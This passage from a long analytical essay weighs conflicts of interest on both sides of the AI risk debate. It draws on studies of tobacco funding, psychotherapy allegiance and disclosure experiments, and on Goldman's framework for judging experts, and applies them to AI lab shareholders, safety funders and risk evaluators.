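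In the study, reviewers with tobacco ties were about seven times as likely as independent reviewers to find no harm (94% against 13%). *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news item on the study, stated that they were "88 times more likely" to do so, which is impossible because 88 times 13% is more than 1,100%. The 88 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of 29 to 2 with the odds of 10 to 65, after adjustments. Three quarters of the review articles didn't disclose who had paid for them.

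Money may nonetheless have changed few scientists' minds. The industry could have found scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write more. Bero and Grundy describe decades in which the industry funded research that suited it, suppressed research that didn't, and passed the useful results to the press and policymakers. Readers would have been misled either way, but the sevenfold gap is too large to use as an estimate of how much a payment changes one person's judgement.

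Funders can also distort a field without anyone reaching a false conclusion. Bero and Grundy give the example of Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship steered obesity research towards exercise and away from diet. Even if every exercise study was sound, the public would still have had a one-sided view of obesity.

### Researchers who believe in their treatment

Few psychotherapy researchers get rich from a trial, but many have spent their careers on one kind of therapy. Researchers call a preference for a treatment "allegiance". *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* explains that nobody can run a double-blind trial of talking therapy, so these trials lack the usual protection against an experimenter's hopes. A researcher who prefers one treatment might train the therapists poorly in the rival treatment or leave a disappointing result unpublished.

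Thomas Munder and colleagues pooled 30 earlier meta-analyses in 2013 and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and the results of trials. The correlation doesn't prove that belief distorted the results, because researchers may come to prefer a therapy after seeing it do well. But *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes an earlier analysis by Munder's group of 79 comparisons from 48 studies of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress. In that analysis, the link with allegiance was stronger in studies with weaker methods. If researchers were only favouring therapies they had already seen do well, the link ought to have been about as strong in the careful studies.

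Allegiance can change which treatments look effective. According to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a supportive therapy for depression did as well as its rivals once researchers accounted for allegiance. The article describes allegiance as an ordinary tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not an attempt to cheat. One remedy it mentions is a trial in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side.

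In 2010, Mark Cope and David Allison named a similar problem "white hat bias", which is the distortion of research "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends", as quoted in *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* They checked how later papers had cited two trials on sugary drinks and weight, and found that most overstated the results. The 2023 New York Times essay that overstated the results of an AI Impacts survey made the same kind of error.

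Allison has received funding from the drinks industry, so this accusation also came from someone with a stake in it. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* finds white hat bias in research on breastfeeding and, more recently, ultra-processed food. The article on sweeteners suggests that academics gain little by agreeing with industry and risk stigma or exclusion from expert committees if they work with it, but calls its own explanations "pure guesswork". The evidence for white hat bias is thinner than the evidence for allegiance, partly because someone has to decide what a fair summary would have been, and their own beliefs may affect that decision.

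Some of these effects fit on a common scale, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within a group.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Auditors imagining they work for the company or for an investor | 0.4 |
| Sellers' agents and buyers' agents, varied pay | 1.2 |
| Sellers' agents and buyers' agents, flat fee | 1.0 |
| Researcher allegiance, converted from Munder's correlation | 0.5 |

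The agents' figures measure the difference between two partisans, so the effect on each is perhaps half as large. If so, an assigned role and a long-held belief have moderate effects of roughly the same size. The comparison is crude because the experimenters assigned roles at random, while the therapists already held their beliefs. The tobacco reviews don't belong on this scale, since the industry may have chosen its authors for their opinions. Nothing in the table isolates the effect of a personal fortune.

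### Is conviction a conflict of interest?

If conviction can distort research about as much as a role can, it should arguably be treated as a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy disagree, as described earlier. Lisa Bero has her own stake in the question, because she built much of her reputation on studies of industry money, including the tobacco study.

Her best evidence concerns institutions that adopt the wider definition. She and Grundy cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had excluded from its advisory committees for "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a drug or device. A government that barred researchers from an AI evaluation panel because they had warned about AI could easily favour industry in the same way.

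Bero and Grundy would manage beliefs and money separately. Their model grant panel includes people with opposing opinions, who write short statements about their background and how it might affect their decisions. Fewer than half of the panel's members are allowed to have financial conflicts, and those members stay out of discussions and decisions that involve their financial interests. Bero and Grundy also count close personal relationships as conflicts of interest, because people predictably help their friends. By that standard, Karnofsky's marriage is a conflict of interest, but his opinion about pausing AI is not.

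*Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse to perform procedures on grounds of conscience, makes the best opposing case, that moral interests may be a more potent source of conflict than money. A doctor who objects to abortion may win recognition from colleagues who share her beliefs, and she also preserves her sense of integrity. The article adds that the conflict doesn't depend on her gaining anything, and could arise even if her refusal damaged her career. The argument also applies to AI safety. A researcher who turned down a lab's salary has shown that money isn't her motive, but she may have more reason to believe that the sacrifice was necessary.

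*Understanding "interests"* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of ideas. Adam Smith, Jeremy Bentham and Max Weber all thought that people had interests other than money, and Bentham's list included power and curiosity. This is a good reason not to treat the narrow, financial meaning as the natural one, but it doesn't show which definition would work better for a regulator.

Research on allegiance weakens one of Bero and Grundy's tests for a real conflict of interest, which is that it biases people in a consistent direction. Once we know which therapy a researcher prefers, we can predict which therapy her trials will tend to favour. Bero and Grundy's argument is stronger for whole fields. Psychotherapists prefer different therapies, so some of their biases cancel out, while tobacco money consistently biased research in the same direction.

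The biases of AI safety researchers may not cancel out. If most of them were already worried about AI when they entered the field, their judgements could lean the same way even without a sponsor. Rules for individuals wouldn't correct that. Bero and Grundy's mixed panel might, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a belief.

*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* reports that the legal scholar Marc Rodwin would resolve the argument differently, by dividing conflicts into incentives and conflicting loyalties. Shares in Anthropic are an incentive, while a safety researcher's attachment to colleagues who have staked their careers on AI being dangerous is a loyalty. A critic can then point to the attachment without implying that it works like a bribe.

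### What happens when people disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, and NBC used it for its Tarbell fellow. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure helps the person being advised.

In an experiment reported in Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. Some students acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser sent a suggestion to a guesser, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds. Guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Depending on the version, advisers earned more if the guess was accurate or if it was too high. In one version, a note in large type warned the guesser that the adviser's pay rose with the guess.

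| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4. Guessers who saw the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, a difference that could have been chance and was too small to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guesser had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Or advisers may have expected the guesser to discount their advice, and inflated it to compensate.

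Advisers in the coin experiment also gave private estimates, for which they could earn a bonus by being accurate. These estimates hardly differed between the versions, so most of the exaggeration was probably deliberate. The agents who valued a company, by contrast, were biased in their private valuations too. The coin experiment therefore shows how disclosure affects people who know that they are exaggerating, and is less informative about sincere ones. Students in the experiment also tended to undervalue the jars, so a conflicted adviser's inflated figure was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one.

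*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the team's later experiment on house prices, which avoided this problem. Its 261 participants were fairly good at valuing four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from a high guess suggested $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by about 8%, compared with 20% in the coin experiment.

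Sunita Sah, a psychologist at Cornell University, repeated the house experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Like the original team, she found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the estimates of the people they advised. The claim that disclosure can make advice more biased has held up better than the claim that it leaves the people receiving the advice worse off.

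Even the first claim depends on the setting. In one experiment on financial advice, disclosure hurt the adviser instead of the client, and advisers didn't exaggerate more. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms are to put the client first. Moral licensing also looks less dependable than it once did. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, it was much stronger when someone was watching.

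Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments that favoured disclosure made lying too easy to spot. In one, many advisers gave figures outside the range they knew to be possible, and feedback exposed them. In another, a listener who chose to punish bad advice could be sure of punishing the liar. Doctors with ties to opioid makers were harder to catch, because many could plausibly believe that their patients needed the drugs.

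Cain was defending his own earlier experiments, in an article that declares no conflicts of interest. That declaration is correct under Bero and Grundy's definition but may not be under the one in *Beyond Money*. His argument is sound nonetheless, and forecasts of AI catastrophe are closer to the opioid case than to a jar of coins, because nobody can promptly check them against a known answer.

Listeners have trouble acting on a warning about bias even when they believe it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still shifted towards the suggestion, and the warnings had no significant effect.

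Experts may not adjust their judgement even when they are told about a conflict of interest. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which telling reviewers about authors' declared conflicts made no difference to how they rated manuscripts. The ratings would have been the same whether the reviewers judged the work on its merits or did not know what to do with the information.

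Disclosing a conflict can also make people too wary of good advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 participants on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict, and described a "disclosure penalty". A safety group that publishes its donors' holdings could face a similar penalty despite doing sound work, while a group that keeps its donors secret avoids it. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, adds that disclosure can lower trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, since a patient who refuses may seem to be accusing her doctor. This pressure probably matters less to someone reading a lab's risk report at home.

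### What carries over to AI

Roles and beliefs can bias even people who are trying to be honest, so the sincerity of a lab's chief executive or a campaigner is poor evidence that they are right. Confidence is also poor evidence, as the agents' bets showed.

People also see conflicts of interest more clearly in others. Loewenstein and his colleagues compared how physicians and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest rules, and Carnegie Mellon University reported that both groups showed motivated bias about the rules for their own profession. Loewenstein had the idea after hearing doctors object to a hospital's policy and wondering whether their objections would sound ridiculous if they were about another field. Builders who dismiss the effect of their shares, and advocates who dismiss the effect of their careers, could ask the same question about their own arguments.

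Bias can probably affect judgements about AI more than it affected those in most of these studies. Moore and colleagues chose accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer, and allegiance mattered most where the methods were weak. Experts have no agreed method for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and no panel of professors knows the answer.

The numbers from these studies can't be applied to the AI debate. A gap of half a standard deviation between therapy trials doesn't show whether a safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would have said 10% in another job. The experiments also lasted about an hour and involved small sums, whereas people in AI spend years among colleagues who share their views, and some own stock worth millions.

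None of these studies measured judgements about AI risk. The surveys of AI researchers described earlier did, but they couldn't separate the effect of a job from the reasons for taking it. Researchers could separate the two with Babcock and Loewenstein's design. They could give several hundred machine-learning engineers the same confidential test results for an unreleased model, and randomly assign each to advise either the lab or a group campaigning for a delay. Half would learn their side before reading the results and half afterwards. Each would then privately estimate the chance of specific failures in the six months after release, and be paid later for accuracy. If the two sides disagreed more when they had learned their roles first, the extra disagreement would measure how much a role alone changes how engineers read evidence about AI.

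## Are the two charges symmetric?

Roles and beliefs can bias honest people on either side of a dispute. The two sides could still differ in how much they stand to gain, what they can do with a biased judgement, and who suffers if that judgement is wrong. The table lists a verdict on each of eight points.

| Point | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Size of the stake | far larger for lab founders, but closer for ordinary staff |
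| Personal wealth or an institution's budget | mostly personal wealth for builders, mostly budgets and salaries for advocates |
| Direction of the interest | clear when a lab judges its own model or an advocate judges AI in general, otherwise unclear |
| Earnings elsewhere | similar for engineers, worse for advocates in policy and campaigning |
| Power | much greater for builders, who can release a system |
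| Cost to others of a mistake | the worst case is far worse if builders are wrong |
| Disclosure | patchy on both sides, and best where the law requires it |
| How soon a mistake shows | within months for ordinary product faults, perhaps too late for a catastrophe |

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nobody at a safety nonprofit earns anything comparable from the danger from AI being large. But how tempted people are to shade a judgement depends on how much they would lose by giving a particular answer.

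Suppose a finding of danger delays a model and Anthropic's shares fall by 5%. Amodei has about 240.6 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, so he would lose about $1 billion at the offer price. An employee with $100 million of stock would lose $5 million, and an engineer with 10,000 shares would lose $41,500. If a safety researcher earning $150,000 a year lost her job because she decided the danger was small, and took three months to find another, she would lose $37,500. Ordinary staff on the two sides may therefore face similar temptations, while founders and early employees face much larger ones.

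Advocates' money mostly comes as grants to organisations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had almost no revenue in 2024. The research group FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments made in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). A director can't keep such a grant for herself, but it pays her salary and lets her lead a larger staff. Coefficient also encourages its grantees to consider paying higher salaries to compete for talent. If they do, it will be harder to defend safety researchers by pointing to the money they gave up.

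Labs have budgets to protect too. Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and can't cancel most of those agreements, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. It must pay for this capacity even if it decides a new model isn't safe to sell.

It is less clear which way an advocate's interest runs when her donors own shares in the lab she is judging. Money could also draw safety groups into building AI. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers*, a post on the effective altruism forum, argues that they have an incentive to work on making AI more powerful because much more capital is available for it. It adds that no organisation has drifted the other way, from building AI to safety.

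Engineers on both sides could often find similar work elsewhere. But a lab engineer who resigns keeps the shares she has already earned, while a safety engineer's salary stops when she leaves. Coefficient has made resigning easier for lab staff, whom it considers promising founders, by funding people to start safety organisations through Project Tailwind.

### Power, harm and disclosure

Anthropic decides when to release its models. An advocate who wants to stop a release has to persuade someone else, such as a legislator or the lab. The Foundation for Freedom Online worries that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees". This worry would be more serious if Congress adopted Amodei's plan for licensed testers, whose findings could lead the government to block a model. At present, METR can publish a critical report but can't stop a release.

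Safety grantmakers have a lot of power over their own field. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Moving quickly may be sensible if time is short, but a conflict of interest is more serious when grantmakers have wide discretion and little independent review.

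Mistakes on either side could lead to deaths. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, describes people who call slowing AI a form of murder because AI could prevent deaths. Amodei also has a personal reason to care about delay. According to the Hindustan Times, his father died of a disease that later became curable.

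Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and advocates delayed it by two years. The delay would cost two million lives. If it also removed a tenth of the risk of human extinction, it would save more lives than it cost whenever that risk was above 0.25%, given a population of eight billion:

*0.1 × 0.25% × 8 billion = 2 million*

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is enough to justify the delay. The sceptics in the follow-up put the risk of a broader kind of catastrophe at 0.12%, and someone who gave extinction that same figure would reject the delay. The million lives and the tenth are round numbers I chose for illustration, and the calculation ignores future generations.

 

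Stock-market law has made Anthropic unusually open about its owners. Anyone can look up how many shares each founder holds, but Moskovitz hasn't published the size of his stake in the company. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so it doesn't have to publish a similar filing. Safety funders publish many of their grants, but not all. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the effective altruism forum, bases its 2025 estimate for Coefficient on public grants because its compiler didn't know the total for private grants.

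### "Everyone is paid"

Some people think the two charges cancel out. Matthew Adelstein, the student who defends effective altruism, told Roytburg that a serious risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. The same reasoning applies to builders, whose wealth doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog director, wrote that the accusation fits the accusers as much as their targets.

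The best argument for this position is that it is too easy to explain people's conclusions by their motives. A critic can attribute a researcher's high estimate of risk to her salary and an engineer's low estimate to his shares, and could dismiss climate scientists in the same way. If a method can discredit any conclusion, it gives us no reason to reject a particular one, so we should argue about the evidence instead.

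But outsiders often don't have the evidence. The buyer and seller of a house both care about the price, but only the seller knows whether the cellar floods. Anthropic likewise knows things about its unreleased models that its critics don't, and it removed much of METR's evidence from the November report. The charges cancel out as arguments about whether AI is dangerous, but that doesn't mean the conflicts are equally serious.

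### Shares and release decisions

Others think the builders' conflict is far worse. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post, points out that nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in shares, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. These evaluators could lose huge sums if their warnings led the company to stop. *AI needs guardrails, not industry self-rule*, by someone who uses AI at work every day, objects that companies profiting from AI sales also help define how much risk is acceptable.

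A builder could correctly reply that owning shares also discourages recklessness, because a disaster could ruin the company, but this deterrent is limited. Suppose a release would raise a lab's value by 5% if all went well, but had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that made the shares worthless. Shareholders would still gain about 4% on average, even if the disaster cost everyone else trillions of dollars.

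A better reply is that paying evaluators in cash wouldn't make them neutral. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients, although the sums were small. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested paying evaluators nothing until they had proved themselves right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude good evaluators who had no other income. The prize might also encourage alarm, since it is easier to prove a model dangerous than safe.

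These replies suggest that the difference in bias may be smaller than the difference in wealth, but they don't affect the difference in power. The builders' conflict is more serious mainly because the company that profits from a release also decides whether it happens.

### Forecasts that are hard to refute

Marc Andreessen complained in his 2023 essay that people who predict an AI catastrophe don't offer a testable hypothesis. This can support the view that the advocates' conflict is worse. A lab can lose customers within months if its model writes bad code, but a campaigner who predicts extinction by 2100 can raise money for decades without anyone proving her wrong. If no catastrophe happens, she can say the rules she campaigned for worked.

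But customers mostly find out whether a model is useful, not whether it could cause a rare disaster. A dangerous model could sell well until the disaster happened. Anthropic warned in its filing that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic. A builder's claim that there will be no catastrophe is therefore about as hard to test as the campaigner's claim, and we might discover the builder's mistake only when it was too late to correct.

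Advocates also make predictions that people can check sooner, such as the specialists' forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament. The objection is strongest against campaigners who talk only about distant catastrophe, and weaker against METR, whose estimates of AI progress other researchers can check against later models.

### $725 billion and $1.8 billion

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest up to $725 billion in 2026, mainly in equipment for AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that by late October their plans came to between $720 billion and $740 billion, and they had already spent more than $515 billion.

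Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* put Coefficient's total AI safety grants since 2017 at $336 million, less than the 2025 figure alone, so that estimate was probably far too low. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Many of these figures are guesses, and the *Bulletin* counts some money twice.

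The four companies are therefore investing about 400 times as much as philanthropists are giving to AI safety. This difference in resources helps explain why a handful of outside evaluators would struggle to keep up with a lab, and why labs can run experiments that safety groups can't afford.

The funding gap doesn't measure how biased anyone is. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that the four companies invested $410 billion in 2025. That was about 750 times that year's safety giving. The ratio nearly halved in a year, but engineers didn't become half as biased. Neither Microsoft's data-centre budget nor Coefficient's grants to Redwood measure what an individual engineer or researcher takes home. Spending on persuasion would be a better measure of each side's influence on public opinion, and that gap is much smaller. By its own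 count, Public First spent more than Leading the Future in the midterms.

### When a lab warns about its own product

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list their risks before they go public, but that doesn't explain why Amodei also publishes long essays about the danger.

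Anthropic's warnings have not stopped its sales from growing. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. But the company may have grown because Claude is useful, and it might have grown even faster without the warnings.

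The warnings could also attract investors. Anthropic described its approach to AI risk as "different" from a typical company's, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An investor could conclude that the technology is powerful and that Anthropic is the safest company to back. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

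Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company may have expected investors to prefer powerful technology to restraint. A lab can therefore gain from one warning and lose from another, so we have to judge its interest in each claim separately.

| What a lab might claim | How it could gain | How it could lose | Where its interest points |
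|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general could be catastrophic | its technology looks powerful | voters turn against AI | unclear |
| Open-weight models are dangerous | fewer free competitors | very little | towards saying it |
| All labs should slow down together | it keeps its lead, if it has one | slower growth | depends on its position |
| Our next model must wait | publicity | sales, and perhaps its lead | usually against saying it |
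| We can't yet control superintelligence | little | investors lose confidence | against saying it |

Elon Musk's case shows why a speaker's position matters. In early 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Four months later, according to Salon, he announced his own AI company, xAI. A pause would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer caught up. But Musk had consistently called AI an existential threat, so the commercial motive explains the timing better than it explains the belief.

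Shane Legg called advanced AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. The company had little to sell then, so he was probably not trying to win customers. The warning could still have appealed to investors who shared his fears, and Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind that year.

Torres argues that people who fear AI have done more than anyone to start the race to build it, and that governments should stop listening to them. The history doesn't show that the fears are false or insincere, because someone who expects others to build AI anyway may think it safer to build it too.

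The Hindustan Times reported that on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. The promise cost nothing that day and may have reassured investors, but keeping it could be very expensive. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals unless it can get its AI to improve itself. If that is right, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to break the promise as soon as a rival was about to overtake it.

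## How should an observer weigh claims from interested parties?

People who reject a claim because of its source commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a mathematician takes a bribe to publish a proof, other mathematicians can still check every line of it. Likewise, anyone can read California's SB 53 and see that its heavier duties begin at $500 million of annual revenue, so it doesn't matter whether an Anthropic lobbyist or a law professor points this out.

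Motives start to matter when the listener has to take someone's word. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the details his company removed from METR's November report were commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't read them to check. They have only his testimony, and its value depends on whether he would have said the same thing if it weren't true. His shares are relevant to that question, so mentioning them is not always an ad hominem attack.

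A lab's safety report usually combines argument with testimony. METR could criticise the sample size and wording of an Anthropic staff survey without knowing the motives of the people who ran it. But a reader who can't see the underlying test results has good reason to ask who reported them.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

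Laypeople often can't judge whether an expert's premises are true, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats answering them all as a sign of greater knowledge. He warns that quick, polished replies are a much poorer sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Dario Amodei did fairly well at answering Nathan Calvin's nine criticisms, because he replied to them in public and conceded some points. Dustin Moskovitz did less well at answering Kevin Bass, because his reply didn't address the main complaint.

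Credentials are less helpful in this dispute, because eminent people disagree about the danger. Goldman also regards credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award them check that a candidate accepts the field's methods and basic facts. A fellowship in AI safety is therefore partly a sign that established safety researchers approve of its holder.

Goldman argues that if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about a second, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the second expert. If both experts are compromised by their interests, a real difference in degree still matters. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be because companies paid to study their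 most promising drugs.

He worried more about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders find these harder to see. One of his examples is a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence to improve its chances of funding. Critics now say something similar about AI safety, and the example could also describe AI researchers who exaggerate what their models can do.

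Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see the answer. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows the subject. On this measure, the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament did slightly better than the superforecasters, though only on short-term questions about AI progress.

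A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that they will reliably reach better-justified opinions by judging the experts instead. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks the more basic question of why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all. One answer is that a judgement is evidence only if the expert is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

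### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability that a speaker would make a statement if a claim is true, divided by the probability that she would make it if the claim is false. A listener can update her opinion by multiplying:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). A builder calls the system safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. An advocate calls it dangerous 95% of the time when it is dangerous and 70% of the time when it is safe.

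| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio for danger | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 20% |
| The builder says "safe" | 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.67 | 14% |
| The advocate says "dangerous" | 0.95 ÷ 0.70 = 1.36 | 25% |
| Both of these statements | 0.67 × 1.36 = 0.90 | 18% |
| The builder says "dangerous" | 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4 | 50% |
| The advocate says "safe" | 0.05 ÷ 0.30 = 0.17 | 4% |
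| The builder says "dangerous", and alarm is good for business | 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33 | 25% |

When an AI builder calls a system safe and a safety advocate calls it dangerous, as everyone expects, an observer's view of the system barely changes. She learns much more when either of them says something unexpected. It is especially informative when an advocate calls a system safe, because advocates almost never say that about a dangerous one.

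In the last row, the builder has a reason to sound alarmed and calls a safe system dangerous 30% of the time instead of 10%. This cuts the listener's estimate that the system is dangerous from 50% to 25%. People who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing" are in effect arguing about this false-alarm rate. The rate is probably higher for warnings about AI in general than for a statement that the lab's own next model must wait.

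Nobody knows the true percentages for any real builder or advocate. Writing down guesses is still useful, because people in the experiments described earlier adjusted poorly even for biases they knew about. Written guesses also show where two observers disagree. One may think Anthropic would rarely warn about a harmless model, while the other thinks it often would. They can then look for past cases.

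### Ten voices or one

If one advocate's warning raises a listener's confidence in a claim from 20% to about 25%, it multiplies her odds by 1.36. Nine more warnings should bring her to about 84% if all ten advocates reached their views independently, but she should stay at about 25% if the other nine simply repeat the first.

Goldman proves the point with two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by this:

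*P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)*

A blind follower agrees with X whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction equals 1 and his opinion adds nothing. The fraction is also 1 for a follower who agrees with X 40% of the time in either case. Y's opinion adds something only if he is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. He might, for example, have run his own experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning before accepting it.

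Goldman thought that experts in the same field usually share some influences, and people in AI safety do too. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Many other people worried about AI have read it too. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August and wrote that humanity "may not survive", had been on the British Mathematical Olympiad team with Coxon.

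But Coxon didn't get all his opinions from Bostrom. He had early access to OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2023, and he told Hindustan Times that AI improved at mathematics much faster than he had anticipated. An observer should therefore count his warning as partly new evidence. If venture capitalists who call the fears overblown own shares in the same start-ups and appear on the same podcasts, they aren't independent of one another either.

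### What people gave up

Some people in this dispute have lost money, or risked losing it, because of their beliefs. That is good evidence that they were sincere, because few people would risk or give up much money to support a claim they thought was false.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. OpenAI's exit papers included a promise not to disparage the company, and departing employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and in a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c started, he estimated that the shares he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

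According to Business Insider's Getahun, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it. The company later told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost much less than he feared. But his sincerity depends on what he expected when he refused to sign, and he expected to lose most of his wealth.

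He explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet." His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he valued being able to speak, but it doesn't support any particular forecast he made afterwards. An earlier confidentiality agreement still bound him, so outsiders didn't hear everything he knew.

In the same discussion, simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders could repay part of Kokotajlo's loss and so encourage others to refuse. This would help people who couldn't otherwise afford to speak, but it would also make each refusal weaker evidence of sincerity, since someone who expects repayment gives up less. Another participant thought that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify someone from leadership in AI safety. Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have helped his career in that field, where he has since started a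 group that forecasts how AI might develop.

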